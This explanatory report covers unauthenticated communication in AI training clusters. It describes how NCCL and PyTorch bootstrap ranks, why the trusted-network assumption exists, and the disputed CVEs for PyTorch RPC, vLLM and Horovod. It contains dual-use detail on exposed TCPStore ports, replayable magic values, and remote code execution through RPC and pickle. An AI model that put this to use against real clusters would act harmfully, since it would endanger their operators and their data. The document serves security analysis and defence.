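# Unauthenticated communication inside AI training clusters

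## How machines in a training cluster talk to each other

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers that train one model together. Each computer holds several chips, called accelerators, that do the arithmetic. These are usually graphics processors (GPUs). Training a large model is too much work for one computer, so the accelerators split the work and keep exchanging intermediate results over a network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that Meta designed to join hundreds of thousands of GPUs in neighbouring buildings.

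Most of this exchange is unauthenticated, meaning that the receiving machine does not verify who sent a message, and most of it is also unencrypted. *Setup*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's communication library NCCL, warns that the library does not encrypt network traffic by default and that users must provide a secure network. The design relies on the network being trusted, so any machine that can reach a service may use it. How safe that is depends on what the messages do, which wires they cross and who else can access those wires.

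### One training step

A job begins with a launcher, a program that starts many copies of the same training script, usually one per GPU. Each running copy is called a *rank*, and the n ranks in a job are numbered 0 to n−1. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a launcher called torchrun, which gives each rank its number, the total number of ranks and the network address of the machine that runs rank 0.

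At this point the ranks know little beyond where to find rank 0. They find each other in the *bootstrap* phase, over ordinary TCP connections. One process creates an identifier for the group, the application passes it to the others, and each rank presents the identifier when it joins. The ranks then swap the details they need for faster connections. This is slow in a very large job. Si and colleagues report that at 100,000 GPUs the last rank waited 100 seconds to connect to the bootstrap server, and that at 96,000 GPUs the standard version of NCCL took more than four minutes to initialise. Meta's version was up to eleven times faster. The delay matters because hardware fails often at that size, and a long training run has to restart and repeat the bootstrap phase many times.

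Then training starts. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every rank holds a full copy of the model and reads a different portion of the training data. It uses that data to compute *gradients*, which measure how the error changes as each weight (adjustable number) in the model changes. The ranks combine their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with 128 million weights and eight GPUs. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then takes part in one exchange of 256 megabytes of gradients. Larger models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers also split the model across GPUs, which then have to exchange intermediate results of the calculation too.

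### All-reduce and all-gather

A *collective operation* is an exchange in which every rank in a group takes part. Ranks combine their gradients with *all-reduce*, a collective operation that adds up every rank's numbers and gives every rank the total. Suppose four ranks train a model with only four weights, so each rank has four gradients.

| Rank | Its own gradients | Finished sum it holds after three rounds | What it holds after six rounds |
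|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 0, 3 | second number: 8 | 10, 8, 5, 6 |
| 1 | 4, 1, 1, 0 | third number: 5 | 10, 8, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | fourth number: 6 | 10, 8, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 1, 2 | first number: 10 | 10, 8, 5, 6 |

NCCL can arrange the ranks in a ring, where each rank sends only to its neighbour instead of sending its whole list to every other rank. To sum the first number in each list, rank 0 sends its 1 to rank 1, which adds 4 and sends 5 to rank 2. Rank 2 adds 2 and sends 7 to rank 3, which adds 3 to get the finished sum, 10. The other three numbers go round at the same time from different starting points, so every link is in use. After three rounds, each rank holds one finished sum. Over three more rounds, each rank copies the finished sums it receives and forwards them unchanged. To get averages, every rank divides the sums by four.

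With k ranks and a list of size M, each rank sends 2(k−1)/k × M in the ring, compared with (k−1) × M if it sent its whole list to every other rank. In the 256-megabyte example on eight GPUs, each GPU sends 448 megabytes instead of 1,792. NCCL may use a tree rather than the ring for small messages, because a tree needs fewer rounds.

The last three rounds are themselves a collective operation called *all-gather*, in which each rank contributes a piece and everyone ends up with all the pieces, with no arithmetic involved. Jobs also use all-gather on its own. When a model is too big to copy onto every GPU, each of four ranks can store a quarter of the weights, and an all-gather reassembles each layer just before the ranks need it. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the ring version into basic steps: each rank sends its own block, then receives, copies and forwards other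 blocks, and finally receives the last missing block.

### Three networks

The traffic runs over three kinds of network. The shortest links are inside a machine or, in newer designs, a rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, connects GPUs directly. According to NVIDIA, the 72 GPUs in one Vera Rubin NVL72 rack have a combined NVLink throughput of 260 terabytes per second.

The *training fabric*, or back-end network, connects the accelerators of different machines. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a reference design for clusters of up to 576 machines, gives each machine ports on this fabric that serve all eight of its GPUs. Meta's fabric is a single network that joins racks into zones and zones into buildings, then links each building's switches to those of every other building. Latency between buildings is thirty times that within a rack.

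The *host network*, or front-end network, is ordinary Ethernet and carries the remaining traffic. In NVIDIA's design, this includes users' connections to the job scheduler, access to shared files, and links to outside code repositories and data sources. Bootstrap usually happens on this network, although an operator can configure NCCL to use another interface. The design for 576 machines gives storage its own fabric, while NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* for the newer Rubin machines makes storage a segment of the Ethernet network.

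Every training machine has ports on both the host network and the training fabric, so an intruder who takes over a machine from the host side also gains access to the fabric.

### RDMA, or writing into another machine's memory

With ordinary TCP, a program hands its data to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel copies the data, cuts it into packets and gives them to the network card, and the kernel on the other side does the reverse. The kernel also tracks which program owns each connection and can refuse packets. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this copying becomes a bottleneck. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) removes the kernel from the data path, which engineers call *kernel bypass*. A program registers a region of memory with the network card and sets up a *queue pair*, one queue for sending and one for receiving. It then puts requests directly into the queue,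 and the card fetches the data from memory. The two main networks for RDMA are InfiniBand, which has its own cards and switches, and RoCE, which carries InfiniBand's transport protocol over Ethernet.

In a one-sided write, the sender specifies an address in the other machine's memory, and the network card there puts the data at that address. No program on the receiving machine takes part, and a plain write produces no notice that data has arrived. A firewall in the receiving machine's kernel therefore cannot check an incoming write. Any check has to happen in the card, which compares a few fields of the packet with its own tables. One-sided writes dominate the communication phases of large-scale training, according to *RDMACell* (Yang, Hua and colleagues, 2026).

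A network card can read and write GPU memory directly. In NCCL 2.19, the version Hu and colleagues analysed, a helper thread on the CPU registers a buffer in GPU memory with the network card. The receiving rank then sends a "clear to send" message with the buffer's address and its *memory key*, a number that the sender must present to write there. The sender's card reads from one GPU and the receiver's card writes to the other, without the data passing through either machine's main memory. This works only if the card and the GPU are connected to the same switch inside the machine; otherwise NCCL sends the data through main memory.

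### Four kinds of protection

"Secure" can mean several things here, and in practice a system can have one kind of security without the others. *Authentication* is proof that a message comes from the party it names. A process that joins during bootstrap and claims to be rank 3 would have to prove that the launcher started it as rank 3. *Authorization* determines what each party is allowed to do. Two teams may both have legitimate jobs on the cluster, but neither should be able to write to the other's GPUs. *Encryption* makes the contents of a message unreadable without a key, so someone who recorded the gradients could not use them.

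*Integrity* means that the receiver can detect a change made to a message in transit. In the ring example, if someone changes the 5 that rank 1 sends into a 50, rank 2 adds 2, rank 3 adds 3, and all four ranks finish with 55 instead of 10. Their copies of the model still match, so comparing them would not expose the change. RDMA packets carry checksums, but these only catch accidental damage, because anyone able to build a packet can also compute the correct checksum for it.

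A cluster can have encryption, authentication or integrity protection without having the others. *Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (Pinkerton and Deleganes, 2007) analyses a relative of RoCE that usually runs over TCP. It explains that encryption stops eavesdropping, authentication of every packet's source stops impersonation and connection hijacking, and integrity protection stops tampering. A cluster that encrypted every connection could still admit a stranger as a rank if it set up encrypted connections with anyone who asked.

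### Four positions for an attacker

How much a missing check matters depends on the attacker's position. In each of the four positions below, an attacker can do some things without exploiting any flaw.

The *host-network attacker* can reach the ports that a job opens on the host network but is not part of the job. This might be an intruder on a login machine, or someone who has broken into another service on the cluster. They can open connections, send any bytes and read the replies. They cannot see what the ranks send each other or access the training fabric.

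The *local user* has an ordinary account on a machine in the job and shares its network card. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) define this attacker in *NeVerMore* and consider the situation prevalent in private clusters that use RDMA. Such a user can create queue pairs and send RDMA traffic, but lacks administrator rights, cannot read other users' memory, and is not supposed to be able to put packets into anyone else's connection. It is less clear how often a training job faces this attacker. NVIDIA designs its reference clusters for one organisation with many users, which is consistent with a local user being present, but a big job tends to take whole machines, so there may be no other user on them while it runs.

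The *remote administrator* is an attacker with full control of a different machine on the fabric. Taranov and colleagues took this model from *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021). The attacker can change the machine's network address and send packets with forged contents. They cannot listen to connections between other machines, so they have to guess the numbers that identify a connection before a forged packet will be accepted as part of it. The model also assumes that the link does not use IPsec, a standard method of authenticating and encrypting IP traffic.

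NeVerMore studies networked storage and tests its attacks on storage software. The two positions also apply to training clusters because NCCL uses the same kind of cards and queue pairs, but that alone does not show that the attacks would work there.

The *in-path attacker* controls a switch or cable that the traffic passes through. This is the strongest position and probably the hardest to get. The attacker can read every unencrypted packet, so they don't have to guess anything, and they can also delay, drop or alter packets. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who proposed an encrypted form of RDMA called sRDMA, point out that if the altered packets carry program code, the attacker can run their own code on the receiving machine. According to Pinkerton and Deleganes, an attacker who can both intercept and send traffic can do about as much as the legitimate partner in the connection. An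 attacker could get into this position through physical access, or perhaps through the management network. In NVIDIA's 576-machine design, administrators manage the InfiniBand switches over a separate segment of the Ethernet. That segment shares a physical network with the segment users log in through, and configuration keeps the two apart.

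## How NCCL and PyTorch admit a machine to a job

When a training job starts, the software must determine which machines belong to it. PyTorch and NCCL mostly accept any machine that can open a connection to the right port and send messages in the right format. This is the *trusted-network assumption*, the design choice to treat every machine that can reach a service as entitled to use it. The developers of both projects state it openly, and it leaves whoever runs the network responsible for keeping unauthorized machines out.

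### The assumption in the developers' words

PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that the distributed features are for "internal communication only" and that, "for performance reasons", none of them includes an authorization protocol or encrypts its messages. These features include c10d (the layer that runs collective operations), TCPStore (a small database that the ranks share) and RPC (which lets one rank run functions on another). They all "accept connections from anywhere, and execute the workload sent without performing any checks", so they have no authentication either. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run any code with the privileges of the user who started the job. PyTorch's developers do not count this as a vulnerability, but list it with other risks that users have to manage themselves, such as running a model from an unknown source.

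That wording comes from PyTorch 2.6, and the developers do not seem to have changed their position since. vLLM, a program for running trained models, uses PyTorch's distributed features to connect its machines. vLLM's more recent *Security* documentation repeats these points from PyTorch's guide, describes the lack of security as "known and intentional", and recommends putting the machines on an isolated network behind a firewall.

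NCCL's documentation divides responsibility in a similar way, and extends the user's share to both the bootstrap phase and the high-speed exchange that follows. An older version apparently also gave a reason. According to a set of personal notes on the library, *NCCL API 使用详解*, NCCL provides no secure communication between GPUs, "similarly to MPI and other libraries which are optimized for performance". Scientists were using MPI, a standard for parallel programs, on supercomputers long before anyone trained large models on GPUs, so this approach may be partly inherited.

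*MXNet Security Best Practices* is the most careful statement of trust assumptions and one of the older ones. It covers Apache MXNet, a training framework that the Apache Software Foundation has since retired. The document assumes that everyone involved in training is fully trusted and that nobody can eavesdrop on their messages or tamper with them. Users had to make sure that both assumptions held. Either can fail while the other holds. An intruder who takes over one training machine breaks the first, and an in-path attacker at a switch breaks the second.

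### TCPStore, the shared database

The ranks in a PyTorch job first find each other through TCPStore. Rank 0 starts a server at the address the launcher gave out, and all the ranks connect to it over TCP. If the training script does not create a store, PyTorch creates one when it sets up a group of ranks.

The store holds named values. PyTorch's source file *TCPStore.hpp* lists what a client can do with them: write a value, read it, add to a number, append data, delete a value, or wait until one appears. The options it lists for setting up a store include a port number (29500 by default), the number of workers to expect and a time limit, but no password, key or certificate.

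Suppose four ranks have to wait for each other before they continue. Each rank adds 1 to a counter in the store. The rank that brings the counter to 4 writes a second entry, and all four ranks wait for that entry. This works as long as only the four ranks use the counter, but the store does not record who added what. If a stray fifth client added 1, the counter would reach 4 after only three ranks had arrived, and those three would continue without the fourth. This conclusion comes from reading the code, not from observing a training cluster.

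The waiting scheme comes from a benchmark in *Introduction to Libuv TCPStore Backend* (Wu, 2024), which timed the store with between 1,024 and 98,304 ranks. At the largest size, the old server ran for over 30 minutes without connecting every rank, while the new version, now the default, took 100 seconds. One server on one machine handles all these connections, so any check at this point would have to run 98,304 times on that machine.

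TCPStore listens on every network the machine is connected to, including the host network as well as the training fabric. vLLM's developers had let users specify a private IP address for one kind of transfer between machines, intending that only the private network could reach the store. But PyTorch used that address only on the client side, and the server still listened on every network, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. vLLM's developers worked around this in version 0.8.5 by forcing the store onto the private interface. PyTorch's developers also received a private report of the behaviour and judged it intentional, according to an advisory published by GitLab.

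This case involved one configuration of software for running models, not a training cluster. But the component is the same, so a training job that creates its store in the usual way should be equally exposed. Even if an operator has put the job's addresses on the training fabric, an attacker on the host network may still be able to reach the store unless a firewall blocks the port.

### NCCL's unique ID

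TCPStore carries only small messages. The exchange between GPUs goes through NCCL, which has its own bootstrap:

1. Rank 0 calls an NCCL function that creates a *unique ID* for the group. This is a block of 128 bytes, according to a programming interface for NCCL on Docs.rs.
2. The application passes the ID to the other ranks. NVIDIA's sample code does this with an MPI broadcast. In a PyTorch job, rank 0 normally writes the ID into TCPStore and the others read it there.
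3. Every rank uses the ID to find the process that created it, and reports its own address to that process.
4. The ranks pass their addresses around a ring until each rank has all of them, which is a small all-gather over TCP. In AMD's version of NCCL, a ring of n ranks needs n−1 steps, or about half as many if the addresses travel in both directions, according to AMD's *RCCL environment variables*.
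5. The ranks open the connections that will carry the training data. They use RDMA if the machines support it, as an annotated tour of the source code, *initialization and generation of nccluniqueid*, explains.

NCCL admits a rank in step 3. In an extract from an older version of the code, published on InfoQ, the process that collects the addresses makes two checks. It compares the total number of ranks each newcomer reports with the total it already has, and it checks that no other process has already reported under the same rank number. These checks catch mistakes, such as a job that starts rank 3 twice, but they cannot establish which of the two processes is the real rank 3, because neither has to prove its identity. The code accepts whichever reports first and treats the other as the duplicate.

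A process that has the NCCL ID can find the group and ask to join. NVIDIA leaves it to the application to distribute the ID, so how well it stays secret depends on how the application does that. If the application sends it through TCPStore, anyone who can connect to the store and request the right entry can read it.

Much of the recent engineering on the bootstrap has been about speed. In version 2.23, NVIDIA let applications create several unique IDs for one group, so that the ranks do not all report to the same process. By default, according to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*, NCCL spreads the messages out when more than 256 ranks share an ID, at a target rate of 7,000 messages a second. At that rate, 98,304 ranks with a single ID would need about 14 seconds to report. A rank that cannot connect retries up to 34 times over about a minute, waiting a little longer each time.

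Which attackers can reach the bootstrap depends on the network interface NCCL uses. According to the same documentation, if the operator does not choose one, NCCL prefers an interface whose name starts with "ib", the usual prefix for an InfiniBand card that also has an ordinary IP address. On such a machine, the bootstrap would run over the training fabric by default, while TCPStore would listen on both networks. An operator therefore has to check separately whether an intruder on the login machines can reach the bootstrap and whether they can reach TCPStore.

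### What the magic value does

When a process opens an NCCL TCP connection, it also sends a 64-bit number, which the developers call the *magic* value. The receiving process compares this number with its own and rejects the connection if the two differ.

This number is meant to catch accidental connections, though it looks like a password. AMD's *Environment Variables* says that choosing a common value for a job can "reduce accidental cross-talk when unrelated workloads share nodes and ports". If two jobs run on the same machines, a process from one may connect to a port that belongs to the other, and the number lets the receiver discard the connection. A developer's proposed change on GitHub, *do not keep retrying accept if handshake fails for "proxy" type sockets*, fits this explanation. NCCL's bootstrap code relies on the check to ignore "spurious connections", but the developer found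 that in another part of NCCL, a single one could leave a thread retrying forever and wasting processor time.

NCCL uses two kinds of magic value. Each *communicator*, NCCL's term for a group of ranks that exchange data, has its own value for the bootstrap. A more general value covers other connections, including the TCP connections over which ranks set up InfiniBand. The general value has a built-in default, and AMD suggests replacing it with the job's number in Slurm, a common program for scheduling jobs on clusters. This number distinguishes jobs but is a poor secret, because Slurm normally shows job numbers to everyone who uses the cluster. Even someone who had to guess a seven-digit job number would have only nine million possibilities to try, compared with about 18 quintillion for a random 64-bit number.

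Even a random magic value is much weaker than authentication, because NCCL by default sends it in clear text. Anyone who sees it once can send it again, and the receiver cannot tell the difference. An in-path attacker sees it in the handshake. A host-network attacker cannot see other people's traffic, but may be able to get the value by reading the unique ID from TCPStore. The ID presumably contains the value, because every rank in a communicator needs the same value and the ID is what they all receive.

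The check also happens only once, when the connection opens. The data that follows isn't tied to the number, so the check doesn't protect against someone who alters that data in transit. It is a real obstacle only if the number is random and the attacker can read neither the traffic nor the ID.

### The TLS option

Since 2026, NCCL has supported proper authentication for some of its traffic, but the application must turn it on. It uses TLS 1.3, a version of the protocol that protects web traffic, with a *pre-shared key* instead of the certificates that websites use. Every process in the job must have this secret key before it connects.

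In the handshake, the two sides exchange fresh random numbers. Each side then uses the key to compute a short code from the messages so far, and the other side checks the code with its own copy of the key. The key never crosses the network. Recording the handshake does not help an attacker get in later, because the next connection uses different random numbers. After the handshake, TLS encrypts the traffic with new keys for each connection and detects any change to the traffic.

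NVIDIA leaves TLS out of an ordinary build of NCCL, so turning the option on requires building the library with OpenSSL 3, a widely used package of cryptographic software. The application then has to give every process the same key, at least 32 bytes long, before rank 0 creates the unique ID, and the key has to stay the same until the job ends. If the build has no TLS support or the key is invalid, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted. By contrast, AMD explains that if a user sets a magic value that the software cannot parse, the software gives a warning and uses the built-in default.

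NVIDIA describes the option without giving the version that introduced it. Version 2.32 is a reasonable guess, because the new features listed in NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* do not include the option and AMD's documentation already refers to 2.32.

The option covers the TCP connections that NCCL itself opens:

| What the ranks exchange | Checks by default | With the TLS option |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in TCPStore, including the unique ID | No credential | No change |
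| Addresses in NCCL's bootstrap over TCP | Magic value, number of ranks, duplicate rank numbers | Authentication and encryption |
| Details for setting up InfiniBand connections | Magic value | Authentication and encryption |
| Gradients and weights over TCP | Magic value, when the connection opens | Authentication and encryption |
| Gradients and weights over RDMA | A few fields in each packet | No change |

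The row on InfiniBand setup relies on AMD, which lists this setup among the connections that use NCCL's TCP handshake, and on NVIDIA, which states that TLS covers all traffic through NCCL's socket layer. The TLS option would therefore encrypt the connection details that ranks exchange before they start using RDMA, but not the RDMA packets, which need a different kind of encryption.

TLS does not protect most of the data on a large cluster, because gradients and weights usually travel over RDMA or NVLink. It also does not cover data that processes on the same machine exchange through shared memory, or traffic from plug-ins that replace NCCL's own network code. On a cluster without RDMA cards, NCCL would send the gradients over TCP and could encrypt them.

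The pre-shared key also identifies only the job. Every rank holds the same key, so a process that has it can claim to be any rank. The key is enough to keep out someone on the host network who is outside the job, but it would not stop an intruder who has taken over one of the job's machines and found the key there.

PyTorch's TCPStore needs separate protection because it opens its own connections. If a PyTorch job turned on TLS in NCCL, the unique ID would still pass through the store unencrypted. An attacker would also need the key to join, but could presumably still keep the job from starting by overwriting the ID. NVIDIA leaves key distribution and the launcher's security to the application, which can't safely send the key through the store because anyone who can reach the store could read it there.

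Since version 2.23, NCCL has let operators speed up the bootstrap by moving much of it from TCP to the fast network. NVIDIA turns this option off by default, for reasons unrelated to security. TLS does not cover InfiniBand, so an operator who turned on both this option and TLS would apparently move that part of the bootstrap outside the encrypted channel.

### Where developers do add checks

Some machine learning software that doesn't depend on RDMA also leaves communication between machines unsecured. XGBoost, a library that trains models made of decision trees, runs its own collective operations over TCP. Its developers considered adding security and decided against it. According to XGBoost's *Security disclosure*, the collective module "will NOT support TLS authentication or encryption", for performance reasons, and users should train on a secured network.

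PyTorch's developers chose differently for TorchServe, a tool for serving trained models to users that they no longer maintain. According to its documentation, TorchServe requires an access token by default. Operators of vLLM can require a key from users who send requests over the web, although vLLM's developers warn that the key protects only some of the program's web addresses. Machines running vLLM don't use such a key when they communicate with each other.

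Developers seem to add checks only where they expect strangers to connect, so they left them out of training, where they expect only the job's own machines. Whether they were right depends on how isolated training networks are in practice and how much overhead the checks would add.

### The case for leaving the checks out

The reasons behind the trusted-network assumption fit into an argument with three premises:

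- Premise 1: Only trusted machines can reach these services.
- Premise 2: An attacker who already holds such a machine gains little more from the network.
- Premise 3: Checks would cost too much performance.

The conclusion is that training traffic can reasonably run without authentication or encryption. No single project sets out the whole argument. The PyTorch, NCCL, MXNet and XGBoost developers rely on something like premise 1 when they tell users to provide a secure network. The PyTorch and XGBoost developers give premise 3 as their reason. Premise 2 is a reconstruction, which the argument needs because no network keeps out every intruder forever.

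Premise 1 is about how operators build and run their networks, so it could be true of one cluster and false of another. It is also about machines rather than their users, so a local user on a training machine is already inside the trusted group, whether or not anyone has a reason to trust that person.

Premise 2 covers the case where an intruder gains control of a training machine. The intruder can already read the weights on its GPUs and falsify the gradients those GPUs contribute. In simple data parallelism, each machine holds all the weights, so the intruder can read them all without using the network. On this view, authentication between the machines would come too late to matter.

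Premise 3 covers two kinds of traffic. Start-up messages are small, but tens of thousands of ranks may send them to one server at the same moment, and again after every restart. Gradients and weights are large, and RDMA would lose its speed advantage if the processor had to encrypt every byte.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the checks would bring little benefit, and premise 3 is that they would be burdensome. If strangers could reach the services, the argument could still rest on the other two premises. If an intruder could also gain a great deal from the network, even a burdensome check might be worth having. And if the checks imposed little burden, a small benefit would be enough to justify them. Later sections test the premises one at a time.

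## Messages that carry code, and PyTorch's disputed 2024 flaw

An all-reduce message carries only numbers, and the receiving rank's own script already specifies what to do with them. A forged number can corrupt the sum, as in the ring example, but the sender can't make the rank do anything except add unless the code that handles the message has a bug.

A *remote procedure call* (RPC) is a message that tells the receiver which function to run. PyTorch's RPC framework lets anyone who can send it such a message choose what the receiving machine does. In 2024 a researcher reported this as a critical vulnerability. PyTorch's developers agreed that an attacker could do this but disputed that it was a flaw, because their security policy already warned that anyone on the network could run code.

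### How a call runs a function on another machine

Suppose a process named worker0 wants worker1 to add two arrays. As PyTorch's *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019) explains, worker0's script gives the RPC library the name of the destination, the function and its arguments. The rest is automatic:

1. The library on worker0 puts the function and the arguments into one object, which PyTorch calls a *PythonUDF* (user-defined function).
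2. It turns the object into bytes with *pickle*, Python's standard format for saving objects, and sends them.
3. The library on worker1 rebuilds the object from the bytes, which is called *deserialization* or, for this format, unpickling.
4. It calls the function with the arguments and sends back the result.

The script on worker1 doesn't have to expect this particular request. It only has to have started the RPC library.

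An attacker can run code at step 4 by asking for the right function. Pickle normally saves a function as a name, which the receiver looks up in its own software. The sender can therefore name any function the receiver has, including Python's built-in eval, which runs text as Python code. Arghire's *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft* quotes huntr, a platform that pays researchers for finding bugs in AI software, as saying "there is no restriction on function calls".

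Step 3 is also dangerous. Pickled data is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a function, because Python can't rebuild some objects any other way. Malicious bytes can therefore run code before PyTorch determines which function the sender requested. According to *CVE-2024-7804*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, PyTorch's RPC code passes bytes from the network to pickle's ordinary decoder without validating them.

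Protect AI's *Remote Code Execution in Distributed RPC Framework* (2024) recommends letting RPC call only functions on an approved list. But if PyTorch checked the list only at step 4, the attacker's code could already have run at step 3. To prevent this, the decoder would have to enforce the list too, or the receiver would have to authenticate the sender before decoding anything.

To join the other workers, a process needs a name, a rank number, the number of workers and the address of rank 0, and none of these is a credential. The researcher's proof of concept, which Snyk's *Arbitrary Command Injection* (2024) reproduces, used two machines with one process each. The second joined as an ordinary worker and made the first, the master, run a command that displayed its own network address.

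That attacker was one of the master's expected workers, whereas the warning in PyTorch's policy covers anyone on the network. A stranger would presumably have to take the place of a worker that had not yet joined, or find the port of one already running. The proof of concept tested neither route and did not involve a training cluster.

It is still evidence against premise 2, that an attacker who controls one machine gains little more from the network. In a job that uses RPC, an intruder on one worker can run code on the master, and so reach whatever files and passwords the job can access there. The intruder would gain less on a cluster where every machine in the job uses the same account and shared files, because they might already have most of that access.

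### From report to rejection

The researcher reported the problem on 12 April 2024 and received $1,500. On 6 June, huntr published it as CVE-2024-5480, with a severity score of 10, the highest possible. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each known vulnerability a number, and huntr is one of many organisations, called numbering authorities, that may add entries.

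Linux distributions had to decide how to respond. On 11 June, Bonaccorso (2024) reported the problem to the maintainers of Debian's PyTorch package in *Bug#1072969* and rated it "grave". On 1 October, Bonaccorso closed the report as a "non-issue", citing PyTorch's security policy and the developers' objections, and hoped that the CVE entry would be rejected too.

According to NIST's change history, huntr rejected it the next day. OSV's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, dates the withdrawal to 1 October. The notice that replaced the description states that the numbering authority had rejected or withdrawn the entry but gives no reason.

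### Which versions had the flaw

Published accounts differ on which versions are affected. The CVE entry covered versions "prior to 2.2.2", which implies that 2.2.2 contained a fix. Benatto (2024), in *CVE-2024-5480 python-pytorch*, recorded 2.2.2 as the fixed version in Red Hat's bug tracker. Arghire and Protect AI listed 2.2.2 as affected. AhnLab's *PyTorch’s torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory* directed users to 2.2.3 or 2.3.1, although the next PyTorch release after 2.2.2 was 2.3.0.

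PyTorch's developers most likely never changed this behaviour. Bonaccorso looked through the changes up to 2.2.2 and could not identify a fix. In *Vulnerability in PyTorch allows command injection via RPC on the master node*, heise found no mention of one in the release notes for 2.2.2 or 2.3. Snyk lists no fixed version, and the security policy in version 2.6 still contains the warning. The behaviour is therefore a property of the RPC framework, and upgrading does not remove it.

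The confusion probably arose because version 2.2.2 was the newest release when the researcher reported the problem. "Up to 2.2.2" meant every version so far, and changing it to "prior to 2.2.2" would have made it look as if 2.2.2 had fixed the problem.

### Two more reports

Similar reports kept coming after the rejection. On 20 March 2025, huntr published CVE-2024-7804, in which a malicious PythonUDF object could run code at step 3, while the receiver was unpickling it, rather than at step 4. The same day, GitHub listed it as GHSA-4vmg-rw8f-92f9 in its advisories, which developers use to check their software for unsafe packages.

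The CVE entry lasted less than two weeks. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) records that huntr rejected it on 1 April and that the listed score dropped from 9.8 to 2.6 within the hour. GitHub's *Withdrawn Advisory* (2025) says that GitHub withdrew its advisory a day later because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". In RPC, the unpickling problem gives an attacker little new, because someone who can send a malicious object can usually also ask for a function to be run.

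The other report, CVE-2024-48063, dates from October 2024 and is about RemoteModule, a part of the RPC framework that lets one process create a piece of a model on another machine and run it there. The entry is still on the list, with a note that it is "disputed by multiple parties because this is intended behavior in PyTorch distributed computing" (reproduced by Tenable, a maker of vulnerability scanners). Debian's maintainers asked MITRE, which runs the CVE list day to day, about rejecting the entry.

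The records again conflict over versions. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) gives 2.5.0 as the fixed version, while Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* lists the problem as unfixed in 2.6.0 and rates it "unimportant". Debian is more likely to be right, because its maintainers regard the behaviour as intended and PyTorch's policy describes it as current.

### Documented behaviour or a flaw

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as something that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". This definition favours PyTorch's developers, whose explicit policy is that anyone on the network can run code. A person who does so breaks no rule that PyTorch was supposed to enforce. The feature is meant to run functions on other machines, so it would be odd to call that a bug. Restricting it to a list of approved functions would also be awkward, because users write and send their own.

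The developers do not seem to have written the policy in response to the complaint. PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, a change to the policy file, shows that the warning was already in the file. GitHub numbers a project's issues and proposed changes in a single sequence, and this change has a lower number than the discussion of the CVE. It is less clear whether the warning predates the researcher's report in April.

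The reporters' side can point to the word "implicit". Someone who starts an RPC worker to add arrays may reasonably expect it not to run arbitrary commands for strangers, and may never have read the policy. The RPC documentation warns about many things, including GPU support and timeouts, but the warning that strangers can run code is in the separate policy file. The policy's reason for leaving out checks, performance, is not very convincing here, because looking up a function's name in a list would take far less time than sending the request across a network.

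The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), in force when huntr rejected the first entry, did not settle the dispute. The rules recommended, but did not require, treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. It is doubtful whether this recommendation applied, since RPC has no secure mode that a user could switch on and its insecurity is therefore not really a default setting.

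The program has since rewritten this part. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, an authority may decide that "consistently well-documented and widely-known" defaults are not vulnerabilities, but it should normally treat defaults that "enable direct exploitation" as vulnerabilities. PyTorch's behaviour arguably fits both descriptions, but the new rules do not apply to old entries.

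The developers probably have the better argument about what counts as a flaw in RPC. Their argument that users know the risk is weaker, and the more general claim that a documented risk is not a flaw needs testing on other software.

### How vLLM and Horovod compare

vLLM's developers did treat a similar problem as a bug. The program had a component called PyNcclPipe, which moved a model's stored intermediate results from one machine to another. The bulk data went through NCCL, but the machines also exchanged small control messages as pickled Python objects, using PyTorch's TCPStore. As the previous section explained, operators could set a private address for this traffic, and the store listened on every network regardless.

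An attacker on any of those networks might therefore have been able to run commands on the server. The CVE Program's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025) gives the flaw, CVE-2025-47277, a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026), three parties found the problem independently, one of them at a security lab of the Chinese company Tencent.

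Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates the PyNcclPipe flaw "Moderate" because an installation is at risk only if it runs vLLM's older engine, uses PyNcclPipe in an affected version, is connected to some network besides the isolated one, and relies on the private-address setting to keep strangers out.

The fix in version 0.8.5 restricted where the store listens, and the published descriptions mention no change to the pickled messages. The bug vLLM's developers accepted was that a setting meant to keep strangers out did not work. This is consistent with the PyTorch developers' view, since in this case the software failed to enforce a restriction it was supposed to enforce.

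Horovod, another framework for distributed training, is a harder case for them. Its "elastic" mode lets workers join or leave during a job. The workers coordinate through a small web server, called the rendezvous server, which stores values that they send. According to the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in ElasticRendezvousHandler in horovod/horovod* (2025), the server unpickles a value when it arrives, so anyone who can send it a web request can run code on it, with no misleading setting involved.

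Horovod's entry, CVE-2024-10190, also has a score of 9.8 and lists no fixed version. Huntr published it on the same day as PyTorch's entry, CVE-2024-7804. Within two weeks, huntr rejected the PyTorch entry but not Horovod's.

| CVE entry | Software | What the receiver does with the message | Highest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5480 | PyTorch RPC | Runs the function it names | 10 | Rejected |
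| CVE-2024-7804 | PyTorch RPC | Unpickles it | 9.8 | Rejected |
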